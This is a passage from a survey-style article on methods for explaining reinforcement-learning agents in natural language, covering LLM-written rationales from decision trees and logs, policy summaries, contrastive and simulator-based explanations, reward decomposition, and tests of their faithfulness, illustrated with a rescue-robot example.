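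Learned sentences also carry over errors from the speech they come from. One complete-view rationale refers to a "law" going to the right of the screen, where a player must have meant a log. A participant complained that some rationales, including focused-view ones, mentioned an object that was not present. The team now called the texts "rationales", partly because "rationalization" can suggest making excuses, but the method still doesn't consult the agent's reasoning.

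*Human language explanation for a decision making agent via automated rationale generation* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to generate free-text explanations of sequences of actions as well as single ones. The team tested their models on the video game Pong and on MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, and released an open dataset. Explaining sequences is an improvement because a purpose often shows only over several steps. One step east by the engineer is ambiguous, but six steps that pass two piles of rubble and end in the last unexplored room are much less so. However, the team measured success by agreement with experts' rationales, and an expert watching those six steps still has to infer the aim from the behaviour.

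### The same robot, described both ways

Suppose the engineer follows the Search policy and visits every room before clearing any rubble. To get learned rationales, a developer would ask people to play the engineer and explain their moves aloud. Most of them would probably behave like rescuers and stop for rubble, passing a pile only for a reason such as having seen a bigger one further along. A network trained on their remarks would then attribute the robot's step east to a bigger pile. As in the earlier example, the explanation would be plausible but wrong, even though the system worked as designed. A template would give the correct explanation, "I move on when a room is unexplored", provided somebody had defined a predicate for unexplored rooms.

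Even the template's sentence states only a condition, so the reader has to infer the cause. If unexplored rooms and visible rubble always went together in the log, minimisation would return both predicates joined by "and", without showing which one affected the robot's action. The operator can check each part of the sentence against a column in the log, but could not check a claim that the robot wanted more time to react, because no column records that.

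The two methods also fail differently when an operator asks about something outside their scope, such as whether radio calls affect what the engineer does. No predicate covers radio calls, so a careful developer can make the template program reply that it has no such information. The trained network has no comparable way to report that information is missing. It turns whatever state it receives into a fluent reason for the robot's last step, which the operator could mistake for an answer. For someone who may have to overrule the robot, the template's narrow vocabulary is the smaller risk, though the developer has to do more work beforehand to decide which words it will need.

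## How do large language models write explanations from a behaviour log?

A template program can use only the words a developer has defined for it, and the networks that imitated players' remarks needed hours of recorded speech for each small game. A large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of general text to predict what comes next, needs neither. A developer can describe the rescue task in a page, add part of the engineer robot's log and ask why the robot went east. The answer will be fluent whatever the developer supplies, but its accuracy depends heavily on the prompt, the text the model receives.

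Zhang and colleagues prompt a language model with the rules that a decision tree applied to one decision, and the model writes a local explanation of that decision. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses text descriptions of many logged episodes as the prompt to get a summary of the agent's policy.

### Imitating the policy with a decision tree

Zhang and colleagues first train a decision tree to choose the same actions as the robot. The obvious method, fitting the tree to the logged states and actions, lets mistakes build up. If the tree sends the robot south where the real policy would have gone east, the robot ends up in a situation the real policy would have avoided. The log has no example of what to do there, so the tree's next choice may take the robot further off course.

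DAgger, an imitation algorithm from 2011, deals with this by collecting examples where the tree goes wrong:

1. Fit a tree to the states and actions from the robot's own runs.
2. Let the tree choose the actions, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the original policy what it would do in each of those states, and add the answers to the data.
4. Fit a new tree to the larger set of data, and repeat.

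Zhang and colleagues describe their method as needing only observed states and actions, which is true in the sense that it does not require access to the network's internals. But DAgger has to query the policy in any state the tree reaches, so an operator with only a log of past behaviour could not use the method. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the method, fitted the tree to recorded runs alone. This requires only a fixed log, but without DAgger the tree's mistakes can build up.

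The team ran the finished trees for 5,000 episodes and counted how often they matched the policy's choice. In the rescue task, the tree matched the engineer in 83% of decisions under Search and 96% under Rescue. The figure was 78% in Pac-Man and 75% in BabyAI, where the agent has to reach a red ball among other objects.

The system writes an explanation only when the tree and the agent choose the same action. This precaution is sensible, but it leaves about one in six of the Search engineer's decisions unexplained. These are the decisions the tree's rules fail to predict, so they may well include the ones that puzzle an operator most.

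The hand-written policies are also easier for a decision tree to imitate, because a rule like "Visit every unexplored room, then clear the rubble" is already close to a decision tree. A neural network trained by reward need not follow such a simple rule, and Zhang and colleagues' scores do not show how well a tree would imitate such a network.

### Turning the path into a prompt

To explain one step, a program runs the current state through the tree from top to bottom and records each test along the way. These tests make up the decision path. A template turns each test into a short sentence, such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble".

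The result is accurate but hard to read. One path the team printed has 32 such sentences, and 18 of them only state that one of the robots is not in a particular room. The language model has to find the few sentences that matter and connect them to a purpose.

The prompt has four parts. The first describes the task, the second explains what a decision path is, and the third gives three worked examples, one for each type of robot behaviour. A human expert wrote the examples without knowing which policy the robot was following. The fourth part contains the path and the action to explain. It is the only part that changes from one question to the next, and the program fills it in automatically.

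Zhang and colleagues had to use the first part to correct mistaken assumptions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models reversed north and south on this grid and assumed that rubble blocks the robots, which it does not in this task.

The second part of the prompt describes the tests on the path as "directly related to why the agent chose its action", which is too strong because the tree only approximates the agent. The first version of the paper more cautiously called them rules that the agent "may have reasoned with". The prompt omits this uncertainty, so it presents an approximation as fact and gives the model no reason to express doubt to the operator.

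### The ambiguous step east

Take the engineer at the edge of the grid again, with rubble in view, as it moves east. If it follows Search, its decision path might look like this, in simplified form:

- The robots have visited the room to the south.
- The robots have not visited the room to the east.

Neither test involves rubble, so a language model can infer that the visible rubble played no part in the decision and write that the engineer is exploring. Under Rescue, the path would contain tests such as "the room two steps east contains rubble", and the model would explain the same move differently.

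Zhang and colleagues compared this with two alternatives. In one, GPT-4 received only the current state and the action. The state was a list of 100 ones and zeros that recorded, for each of the twenty rooms, whether the robots had explored it and whether it held a victim, rubble, the engineer or the medic. In the other, GPT-4 also received some logged examples of what the robot had done in other states.

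A human expert checked 20 explanations of ambiguous steps for each combination of method and policy, ten for each robot. When the robots followed Search, 90% of the explanations written from a decision path named the right strategy. None of the explanations GPT-4 wrote with either alternative method did. All or nearly all of them described the robots as rescuing, because GPT-4 defaulted to the behaviour typical of robots in a rescue task.

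Probability theory shows why the step itself could not correct this expectation:

odds of Search after the step = odds of Search before × P(east | Search) / P(east | Rescue)

Both policies go east here, so both probabilities are 1 and the odds do not change. Someone explaining the step from the current state alone can only repeat a prior belief, while the decision path provides further information.

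That prior belief also explains why the alternatives seem to work fairly well when the robots follow Rescue. In ambiguous cases with those robots, GPT-4 was right 60% of the time with logged examples and 70% with the current state alone. If Search and Rescue robots were equally common, these rates would fall to 30% and 35%, worse than choosing between the two strategies at random. A developer who tested the system only on robots that behave as people expect would not notice this weakness.

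The gap is too large to be due to sampling chance, even with only twenty cases. An observed 90% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%, and an observed 0% with a true rate of up to about 17%.

### Other scores

The expert also scored steps that were less ambiguous. Some took the robot towards a goal several steps away, and others completed a goal immediately. In a separate test, the robots ignored victims and rubble and walked a set route, under a policy called Fixed. The table gives the share of explanations that named the right strategy.

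| Robots' policy | Type of step | Decision path | Logged examples | Current state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Goal several steps away | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| Search | Goal reached at once | 100% | 70% | 40% |
| Search | Ambiguous | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Rescue | Goal several steps away | 70% | 75% | 25% |
| Rescue | Goal reached at once | 100% | 75% | 90% |
| Rescue | Ambiguous | 90% | 60% | 70% |
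| Fixed | All | 80% | 5% | 0% |

The decision path did worse than logged examples only for Rescue robots with a distant goal. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Rescue policy's paths are harder to read because it checks for rubble and unexplored rooms together, while the Search policy checks for one and then the other.

Language models can name a robot's strategy more easily than its destination. For Search robots with a distant goal, only 25% of the explanations generated from a decision path identified the room the robot was heading for, and for ambiguous steps 35% did. Even when the Search robot was about to reach its goal, explanations from the decision path named the right room in 70% of cases, compared with 95% for logged examples and 90% for the current state alone. Zhang and colleagues overlook this result when they claim that their method did best everywhere except for Rescue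 robots with a distant goal. An operator could use these explanations to tell whether the engineer is exploring, but she should not rely on them to decide which room to send the medic to.

The team then asked GPT-4 to predict the robot's next action from its own explanation. Given a decision path, it was right 80% to 95% of the time for most types of step. But when a Rescue robot was about to complete a goal, accuracy was only 40% with a decision path, compared with 75% with logged examples. The path contains only the tests behind the present action. If the engineer is clearing rubble, its path contains the reason for that but almost nothing about where it will go afterwards. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding the current state to the prompt, but they did not test this.

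GPT-4's prediction accuracy for the Fixed robots was also 40% with a decision path. With logged examples it was 65%, even though GPT-4 almost never identified the right strategy from them. It had detected that the robots moved north and south and predicted that they would keep doing so, but it had not identified why. So a correct prediction is weak evidence of a correct explanation.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) also report hallucination rates in *Understanding Your Agent*, the preprint in which the hand-scored figures first appeared. The rate ranged from 0% to 15% for explanations written from a decision path and from 12% to 60% for those written from the current state alone, depending on the policy and the type of step. Including logged examples sometimes raised the rate. For the Fixed robots, it was 57% with examples and 30% without, apparently because GPT-4 made fewer claims when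 it had less information. Hallucination did not correlate significantly with prediction accuracy, so an explanation without false statements could still be a poor guide to what the robot would do next.

Zhang and colleagues ran a larger test with another language model, GPT-4o, as the judge. For each step, GPT-4o ranked three explanations, one from each method, against a true account that a program had generated from the hand-written policy. It judged 100 steps per setting, with explanations written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Starling. Random ranking would put each method first a third of the time. For Rescue robots, GPT-4o ranked the decision-path explanation most correct in 50% of cases when GPT-4 wrote the explanations and 68% when the smaller Starling did. Changing the prompt format made little difference.

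Pac-Man was the exception. With GPT-4 as the writer, the explanation based on the current state alone came first for correctness in 40% of cases, compared with 32% for the decision path. One possible reason is that the Pac-Man agent mostly does what people would expect, so a model loses little accuracy by guessing from common sense.

The four models that wrote the explanations date from 2022 and 2023, and their age affects some results more than others. In the first version of the method, only five logged examples fitted into GPT-4's prompt. In the later format, one state of the rescue task takes about 440 tokens (word fragments), so a hundred logged steps would take about 44,000, which would fit easily in current models' prompts. Those steps would probably include several in which the engineer walked away from rubble, and a stronger model might recognise Search from those alone. The 0% for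 logged examples is therefore the figure most likely to be out of date. With the current state alone, which also scored 0%, the prompt lacks the necessary information, so the best a newer model could do is say that it cannot tell.

### Summarising a whole policy

An operator who gets explanations only of single steps has to work out the robot's general habits. SySLLM, short for "Synthesized Summary using LLMs", describes those habits directly. Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, extended the method to longer tasks and described the tests more fully. Unlike the rescue robots, most of their agents were neural networks that had learned from rewards. They trained seven agents for five small grid worlds and for Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft, and added two that acted at random.

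The agent first plays a number of episodes, 50 in each grid world and 5 in Crafter. A program called a captioner turns each state and action into words by fixed rules. For the engineer, an entry might read:

> The engineer is in the north-west room. There is rubble here. The room to the east is unexplored. Action: move east. Reward so far: 0.

The captions then go into a prompt for GPT-4 Turbo, along with a description of the task, notes on how to read the captions, and a request for a concise summary of the agent's policy. The prompt includes no worked examples.

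In Crafter, the captions for a single episode can be too long for the model to accept. The program then splits the log into pieces that fit, has the model summarise each piece, and has it summarise the summaries, repeating the process if they are still too long together. The result covers every episode, but each round of summarising favours what is common. If the engineer abandoned a victim in one mission out of 50, the operator would learn of it only if every round kept that fact.

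A language model also gives a somewhat different summary each time, so the program in the 2025 version generates ten. A second model, called an embedding model, converts each summary Tᵢ into a list of numbers φ(Tᵢ), such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program averages the ten lists to find the centre, c, and measures how far each summary lies from it:

c = (φ(T₁) + … + φ(T₁₀)) / 10

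dᵢ = ‖φ(Tᵢ) − c‖

The method keeps the summary fifth-closest to the centre, as a compromise between generality and detail. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir found that summaries close to the centre tend to make statements that would apply to many situations, while those far from it dwell on particular details.

The 2026 paper calls this a consensus, but the program picks one candidate and discards the other nine, along with any correct observation that only those nine contained. The distance also does not measure truth. The same model wrote all ten from the same captions, so a mistaken assumption like GPT-4's about rescuing robots could appear in most of them, and then probably in the chosen summary too.

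### How the summaries compare with experts'

Admoni and colleagues recruited six graduate students with experience of training RL agents. For each agent, three of them watched a two-minute video and wrote summaries, following the same instructions as the model. The team broke all the summaries into single claims and compared them, scoring 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 otherwise.

Recall is the share of an expert's claims that the machine's summary also contains. Precision is the share of the summary's claims that the experts accept, including claims they had not thought of. Suppose an expert made five claims about the engineer, and the summary contained three fully and one partly. If the partial match counts as half, recall is 3.5 / 5, or 0.7. If the summary contained six claims and the experts accepted five, precision would be 0.83.

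On average, recall was 0.840 and precision 0.839, which is good for a method that needed no training on the task. The paper describes both scores as consistently above 0.8, but four of the eight scored agents have at least one average below that. The lowest was a recall of 0.687, for an agent that had learned to find a key and unlock a door. The three experts' recall scores for that agent were 0.50, 0.64 and 0.92, so they evidently disagreed about what was worth mentioning.

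The experts also rejected some claims outright, including one that an agent frequently checks for walls in its path and in the squares beside it. A log records only where an agent was and what it did, so the model must have inferred the checks from the agent's turns.

The agents that acted at random are a useful test of whether the model invents a strategy where none exists. It did not do so for the random agent in the door-unlocking world, where the summary described unstructured behaviour and needless repetition. The summary of the random agent in Crafter was less satisfactory. It described failed attempts at crafting, a poor survival strategy, little sign of learning from past failures and, oddly, "predictable behavior". A reader would picture a clumsy player rather than a program that picks its moves at random. Yet the experts gave this summary the highest precision of all, 0.929. Each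 claim fairly described what appeared in the video, so a method that scores claims one by one would not penalise the summary for missing the cause.

Admoni and colleagues also compare the summaries with performance figures. For example, they support the claim that the door-unlocking agent turns towards the nearest key or door by citing the agent's 93% success rate and short episodes. But any policy that reached the door quickly would produce similar figures. Counting how often the agent turned towards the nearest key would have tested the claim directly.

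Three quarters of the 192 people in their user study preferred these summaries to video highlights, but this preference does not show whether the summaries are accurate. In *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (2026), an outline of her doctoral research, Admoni argues that the more abstract and fluent explanations become, the harder it is to assess whether they reflect the agent's behaviour. For example, a reader can check "the engineer went east at step 14" against one line in the log, but no single line corresponds to "the engineer has a cautious, exploratory style".

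### Cameras, motors and unfamiliar tasks

Both methods need a state that can be described in words. In the rescue task, the state already consists of facts such as "this room contains rubble", so each test in the tree becomes a sentence. If the engineer steered by camera, its state would be the brightness of thousands of pixels, and a path through the tree might include the test "pixel 11,204 is brighter than 0.6". No language model could find a reason in such a test, even if the tree imitated the robot perfectly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not work with images. They suggest replacing the tree with another kind of model or first extracting meaningful features from the picture, but they have not tried either.

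SySLLM has the same problem one step earlier, because somebody has to write the captioner for each task. Admoni and colleagues propose using a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, to caption camera images. This could remove much of the manual work, but any object the model misidentified would enter the summary as a fact about the robot's surroundings. The captioner might also mention the rubble but omit the shadow that the robot's network was actually responding to, in which case even a very good language model could not give the right reason in the summary.

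Low-level motor commands are difficult for a different reason. They are easy to describe, but the descriptions explain little. "The left wheel turned at 0.31 metres per second" is accurate, and a robot might issue ten such commands every second. Zhang and colleagues expect their method to work better for statements such as "the robot went to the kitchen" than for velocity commands. A developer could first group the commands into larger actions, but the explanation would then depend on where the developer decided each action begins and ends.

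The task must also be familiar to the language model. Zhang and colleagues would not expect good explanations of neurosurgery from a model that lacks the specialist knowledge. But familiarity also caused GPT-4's false assumption about rescue robots. A model needs knowledge of rescue work to explain why anyone would clear rubble, and that same knowledge leads it to assume that the robot will clear rubble. A developer can at least guess which assumptions the prompt has to correct when the task is familiar, but when it is unfamiliar, neither the developer nor the operator may know what the model has assumed.

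### Newer methods

Two methods from 2026 reduce the manual work of describing states, though for a different kind of agent. One of them, *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, 2026), uses a language model to simplify the log into a small set of situations. An algorithm then uses the simplified log to learn a finite-state model, a diagram of the situations an agent can be in and the actions that lead from one to another. For the Search engineer, the diagram might contain "exploring", "returning to rubble" and "clearing rubble", with an arrow from the first to the second labelled "no unexplored rooms left". Another program condenses the diagram into a short explanation.

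Such a diagram could help with the weakness in the decision-path method, because it includes the robot's next action as well as its current one. However, Lopez-Miguel presents it as a proof of concept, applied to an agent that tests computer security by trying to break into 12 vulnerable machines. That agent is itself a language model, so its commands and the computers' replies are already text. If the model that simplifies the log gave two different situations the same name, the diagram would also hide the difference between them.

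*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies language-model agents trained by RL, also summarises logs in stages. It prompts the model to support each major observation with a short quotation and the identifier of the episode it came from. For a rescue robot, the operator could read "the engineer passes visible rubble" and look up the missions cited. This would address the concern about abstract claims that match no line in the log, at least where the model quotes correctly. But the quotations come from summaries of the episodes, so the operator would still have to check the log to see whether the engineer really passed the rubble.

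## How can an explanation say why the agent chose one action rather than another?

Suppose the operator follows such a citation into the log and finds that the engineer robot does walk past visible rubble. She will probably want to know why it goes east instead of clearing the pile. She can't learn this from the log, because the robot never cleared that pile and there is no record of what would have happened if it had.

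Most why-questions ask why one thing happened rather than another. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes Hilton as saying that every such question has an implicit "rather than". Someone who asks why a car took road A wants to know why it didn't take another road, and if the other road was slower, the answer is that road A saved time. An explanation that answers this implicit comparison is called a contrastive explanation. Researchers call the action the agent took the "fact" and the alternative the "foil".

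An explanation depends on the foil, the alternative named in the question. The answer to "Why east rather than south?" might be that the robots have already searched the room to the south, which doesn't help an operator who wanted to know about the rubble. The program that writes the explanation needs information about a course of action the agent didn't take. It can get this from the agent's estimates of future reward or from a simulator that plays out the alternative.

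### Playing out both actions

Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences*, start from the belief that people who don't know RL mostly care about what the agent expects to happen and whether it finds those consequences good or bad. Their method translates states, actions and rewards into terms a user can understand. It then compares the consequences of the fact with those of the foil, which keeps the explanation short because it can omit whatever the two have in common. For the engineer, the result might be:

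> If I go east, I expect to find a victim. If I clear this pile, I expect to find nobody and to reach the eastern room three steps later.

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the simulation behind this method as generating the most probable future from the current state and action, so an unlikely disaster would not appear in it. If clearing the pile had a 20% chance of bringing down a wall, the simulation would show no collapse, even if that danger was the whole reason for leaving the pile alone.

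Changing one action can also have too little effect to explain the agent's choice. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, built a tool called COViz that makes a simulated car take its second-best action, lets its policy continue for seven more steps, and shows the result beside the car's actual course. In some situations the car steered back, so the two videos were almost identical. An engineer forced to spend one step on the rubble might likewise leave it and go east at the next step. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead. The small effect of a single action may be one reason why, according to the survey *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022), van der Waa's team found that people tended to prefer explanations of a policy to explanations of a single action.

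Amitai and colleagues also tested whether people learn more from consequences or from the agent's estimates. They trained three cars with different reward weights for speed, lane changes and the right-hand lane, and asked people which of two rewards had more weight for each car. Participants saw the COViz videos, bars that split the agent's estimated value into the three kinds of reward, or both. In a study with 115 participants, people who saw both were right 64% of the time, compared with 42% for videos alone and 45% for bars alone. In a second study, with 49 people, the figures were 63%, 40% and 48%. The combination may work better because the videos show what an action leads to and the bars show how much each reward adds to the agent's estimate. However, 26 of the 49 people in the second study ranked the combination last.

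Contrast doesn't always improve an explanation. In the user study in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022), people often preferred complete explanations to contrastive ones, and the complete ones were never worse, at least when they were a reasonable size. Leaving out what two options share saves reading time only if they share a lot.

### Splitting a value by time

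An agent that computes action values already has an estimate for the action it rejected (the foil), but that estimate is a single number. Temporal reward decomposition splits the number into the reward the agent expects at each future step. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*. Towers (2025) added language-model summaries and tests with people in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*.

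The method relies on a standard fact about averages, that the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values. With E for "the expected value of", the action value is therefore

Q(s, a) = E[r₀] + γE[r₁] + γ²E[r₂] + …

and each term can be a separate output of the network. Suppose the engineer now earns 2 points for each load of rubble it clears, as well as the 10 points for a rescue, and that the discount factor is 0.9. The nearer pile holds three loads, and there is a victim further east:

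| Step | Discount | Expected reward, going east | Discounted | Expected reward, clearing the nearer pile | Discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| One step later | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Two steps later | 0.81 | 10 | 8.1 | 2 | 1.62 |
| Total | | | 8.1 | | 5.42 |

The columns show the operator what the robot was waiting for, and a program could write:

> I passed the nearer rubble because I expect a rescue two steps later.

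The split can matter even more when the totals are close. Towers gives the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the two paths have similar values, 3.26 and 3.52, but the chest path gives a single reward at the end, while the coin path gives one at every step after the first.

To build such an agent, a developer gives the network N + 1 outputs for each action, one for each of the next N steps and one for everything after that. Training the network only on the total does not recover the right split, presumably because many splits add up to 8.1. Towers therefore trains each output separately. The first is trained to match the reward the agent receives, and each later one to match the value that the output before it gives one step later.

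The agent adds up the outputs for each action and takes the action with the highest total. This is an advantage over the decision trees in earlier methods, because the numbers in the explanation are the ones that decided the action. In three Atari video games, retrained agents scored close to the original agents and ran only about 10% fewer steps per second. But if a developer keeps the old agent and uses the retrained one only to explain it, the retrained one is another surrogate model.

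In Seaquest, an Atari submarine game, Towers compared firing with doing nothing. The forecasts showed firing bringing a reward slightly sooner than waiting, and were the same after that. An accurate explanation would be that the agent fired to score a little earlier, and that waiting would have made little difference.

Even so, the network predicts only the 10 points, so the sentence about the rescue depends on somebody knowing that only a rescue gives 10. Towers proposes combining the split by time with a split by kind of reward, like the bars for the cars. The combined split would show that the points come from a rescue.

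### What the summary leaves out

Towers had GPT-4o turn lists of 40 expected rewards into single sentences. One prompt gave no information about the game, another explained what earns a reward, and a third added a picture of the screen. GPT-4o sometimes left out the most important number. In Breakout, the agent earns a point for each brick it breaks. The highest expected reward in one list was 0.27, which means a 27% chance of breaking a brick at that step because rewards count as 0 or 1. Given the rules of the game, GPT-4o wrote that the agent was likely to break a brick in three steps "with a high level of confidence".

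For one forecast in Space Invaders, the three prompts gave different times for the same peak (two steps ahead, three steps ahead and the next step). A current model might well make fewer such mistakes, but it would still have to be told to keep the probabilities, which can determine the action. If the engineer were only 70% sure of the rescue, its expected reward would be 7, the total for going east would be 5.67, and the robot would still go east. At 60%, the total would be 4.86, and the robot would clear the nearer pile instead. "I expect a rescue two steps later" doesn't show whether the rescue is 70% or 100% likely. At 70%, a small drop in that probability should change the robot's decision, and perhaps the operator's too.

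Towers ran two surveys, but only one tested these summaries. In the other, 26 students rated explanations of agents playing three Atari games. Videos of the agent's past behavior got average ratings between 3.3 and 4.0 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent. Towers acknowledges that ratings can't show whether the students understood anything.

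In the later survey, 100 people tried to identify an agent's goal. Towers trained four agents to play Ms Pacman, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, staying alive, or losing a life as fast as possible. Participants saw a screen and an explanation and picked one of the four goals, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct goal | Average confidence, out of 5 |
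|---|---|---|
| Videos of similar past decisions | 53.0% | 3.48 |
| Summary of expected rewards | 34.9% | 2.94 |
| The agent's next action, in words | 28.7% | 3.25 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.98 |

The summaries beat guessing, but they were only slightly better than naming the next action. With 400 answers for each method, chance could nearly account for that difference. The summaries worked best for the agent whose goal was to lose a life, which participants identified about half the time. Only that agent had negative rewards, so participants just had to notice a minus sign. For the other three goals, accuracy was around 30%, although the rewards arrived at quite different rates. Participants also rated the summaries lowest for ease and understanding, and several complained about the accompanying graph.

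This is disappointing for a method meant to help people without technical knowledge, but the survey did not test contrastive explanation. The summaries described what the agent expected from the action it took, without comparing it to an alternative. For example, they did not explain why the agent passed the nearer rubble.

### A language model that questions the simulator

A program that compares two actions needs somebody to choose the foil. AXIS, which Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, present for settings with several agents, leaves that choice to a language model. When a user asks why a vehicle did something, a program turns the recent positions, speeds and manoeuvres into text and gives it to the model. The model can then send the simulator four kinds of query:

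- WHATIF makes a vehicle carry out a different manoeuvre from a given moment.
- REMOVE takes a vehicle out of the scene.
- ADD puts in a new one with its own start and goal.
- WHAT asks what a vehicle was doing at a given time.

The simulator runs the altered scene and returns what every vehicle did, along with the rewards of the vehicle being explained. After each result, the model writes a draft explanation, then sends another query or stops. It has at most ten rounds before the final version.

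In one simulated scenario, a car moved into the left lane. When the language model DeepSeek-V3 made the car stay in its lane, the car had to slow down for another car that was merging. When the other car didn't merge, the first car drove on smoothly and never changed lanes. The model concluded that the first car had moved over to avoid a conflict with the merging one. This is clearly better than guessing from the log, because the simulator could have contradicted the explanation by showing the car changing lanes even when the other car didn't merge.

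Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten driving scenarios with up to five vehicles. Some scenarios involved irrational drivers or hidden vehicles. Five language models wrote explanations with and without the simulator. A sixth, Claude 3.5, compared each explanation with an expert's account, then used the explanation to predict the vehicle's goal and next action from four options.

| Model writing the explanation | Correctness, out of 5 | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
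|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini (o1 in the paper's description of the tests) | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

The arrows go from the model's results alone to its results with AXIS. With no explanation, Claude got 56% of goals and 53% of actions right.

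Correctness rose for all five models, but the comparison is biased towards AXIS. The models usually wrote about five drafts, and the team reported the one that Claude had scored highest for correctness and user preference combined. The best of five attempts will tend to beat a single attempt even if the simulator adds nothing. The predictions are fairer evidence because the team did not use them to choose the draft. Goal prediction improved for four models, which is encouraging, but next-action prediction improved for only two and got worse for three. The percentages are consistent with about 22 questions per model, so GPT-4.1's gain amounts to three more correct answers.

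No people took part, and Gyevnár and colleagues say that Claude's preference scores were biased. Claude often marked explanations down for omitting exact times and distances, which a human reader might not want. The vehicles also chose their moves with planning algorithms that look ahead at possible futures. A simulator is well suited to explaining such agents, but it may work less well for a neural network that reacts to the current state.

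### Five roles and a water tank

AXIS uses one kind of evidence for every question, while Kim and colleagues' TalkToAgent chooses among several. TalkToAgent divides the work among five language-model roles, each with its own instructions. A coordinator reads the user's question and picks a tool, and an explainer puts the tool's output into words. If the question requires new code, a coder writes it, an evaluator checks whether it does what the user asked, and a debugger advises the coder when it doesn't.

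Kim and colleagues tested a set of explanation tools on an RL agent that sets the voltage of two pumps to keep the water in two connected tanks at the right level. The tools can estimate which measurements most influenced an action, or split the expected reward by type and by time, using a simulator rather than a retrained agent. They can also simulate three types of foil, which are alternatives to compare with what the agent did.

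The simplest foil is a different action, such as holding one pump at 2.5 volts for a while. The user can also ask for a different manner, for example "more conservative". The system translates the word into a number α and moves each new action only part of the way from the last one towards the one the agent actually took:

new action = last new action + α × (agent's action − last new action)

If the pump was at 2 volts and the agent raised it to 5, a conservative version with α = 0.3 would go to 2.9 and then 3.53. An aggressive version with α above 1 would overshoot 5 volts. The formula gives "conservative" and "aggressive" definite meanings, but as written, it smooths the actions the agent took in the original run. A cautious operator would instead adjust to the water level that her own caution had produced.

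Finally, the user can propose a whole new strategy, such as a controller that switches the pumps between two settings. The coder writes this policy as a program, and the simulator runs it.

Across 90 test questions, GPT-4.1 chose the right tool 97.5% of the time when the prompt included examples and 96.6% when it didn't. The smallest model's rates were 88.7% and 85.0%. Writing new policies was harder. The team tried ten such requests seven times each, with up to ten attempts per request. The debugger substantially reduced both failures and the number of attempts. Without it, the coder tended to keep repeating the same error.

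These tests show that the system does what users ask, at least for one well-understood plant, but Kim and colleagues did not test whether users understood the agent better afterwards. Their best example suggests that an expert might. At one point the agent let the water level in a tank move the wrong way before correcting it, which looks like a fault. A simulated agent that did the opposite fixed that tank but worsened the same problem in the other, and overall control suffered. This comparison would give an engineer who wanted to overrule the agent a good reason not to.

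### When the foil is wrong

All of this assumes that the simulator is accurate. Small errors accumulate because each simulated step starts from the result of the last. A simulator with a 2% chance of going wrong at each step would still be right 87% of the time after 7 steps, but only 45% of the time after 40. Kim and colleagues accept that a simulator may not exist for many real applications, and a rescue team is unlikely to have one for a building that has just collapsed. A world model, a network trained to predict what the environment will do next, can replace the simulator, but it will be least reliable in situations that were rare in its training data. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have so far applied RL counterfactuals only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. The driving and water-tank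 simulators are somewhat more realistic, but researchers still control them.

The agent's own estimates need no simulator, but they can also be wrong. An engineer robot that nearly always goes east gains little experience of clearing rubble, so its estimate for the rejected action may be the less accurate one. "I expect a rescue two steps later" would then be a faithful explanation of a bad decision, useful only if the operator reads it as the robot's estimate rather than as fact. If a simulator showed no victim to the east, the operator would learn more from both sources than from either alone, because she would know why the robot went east and that it was mistaken.

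An explanation based on a perfect simulator can still give the wrong reason for an action. The video-game agent, for example, learned to run to the right-hand end of the level, where the coin had always been. A simulator would show that running right collects the coin and stopping does not, so a language model would naturally conclude that the agent ran right to get the coin. The simulation would be correct, but the agent was not trying to get the coin. Changing the action shows only what the action achieves. To find out what the agent responds to, the explainer has to change the situation, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* describes methods that do this by looking for a similar state in which the agent would have acted differently. For the engineer, the answer might be "I would have cleared the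 rubble if the room to the east had already been explored."

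## How can one check that an explanation matches what the agent does?

Someone should check an agent's explanation before an operator relies on it. To test a program that labels photographs, people can write down the right labels and count how often the program gives them. Nobody can do this for a trained agent's reasons, because training produces a network without a list of reasons. Zhang and colleagues knew of no dataset of good explanations of agents' behaviour. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, each of which a false explanation can pass.

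### Substitutes for an answer key

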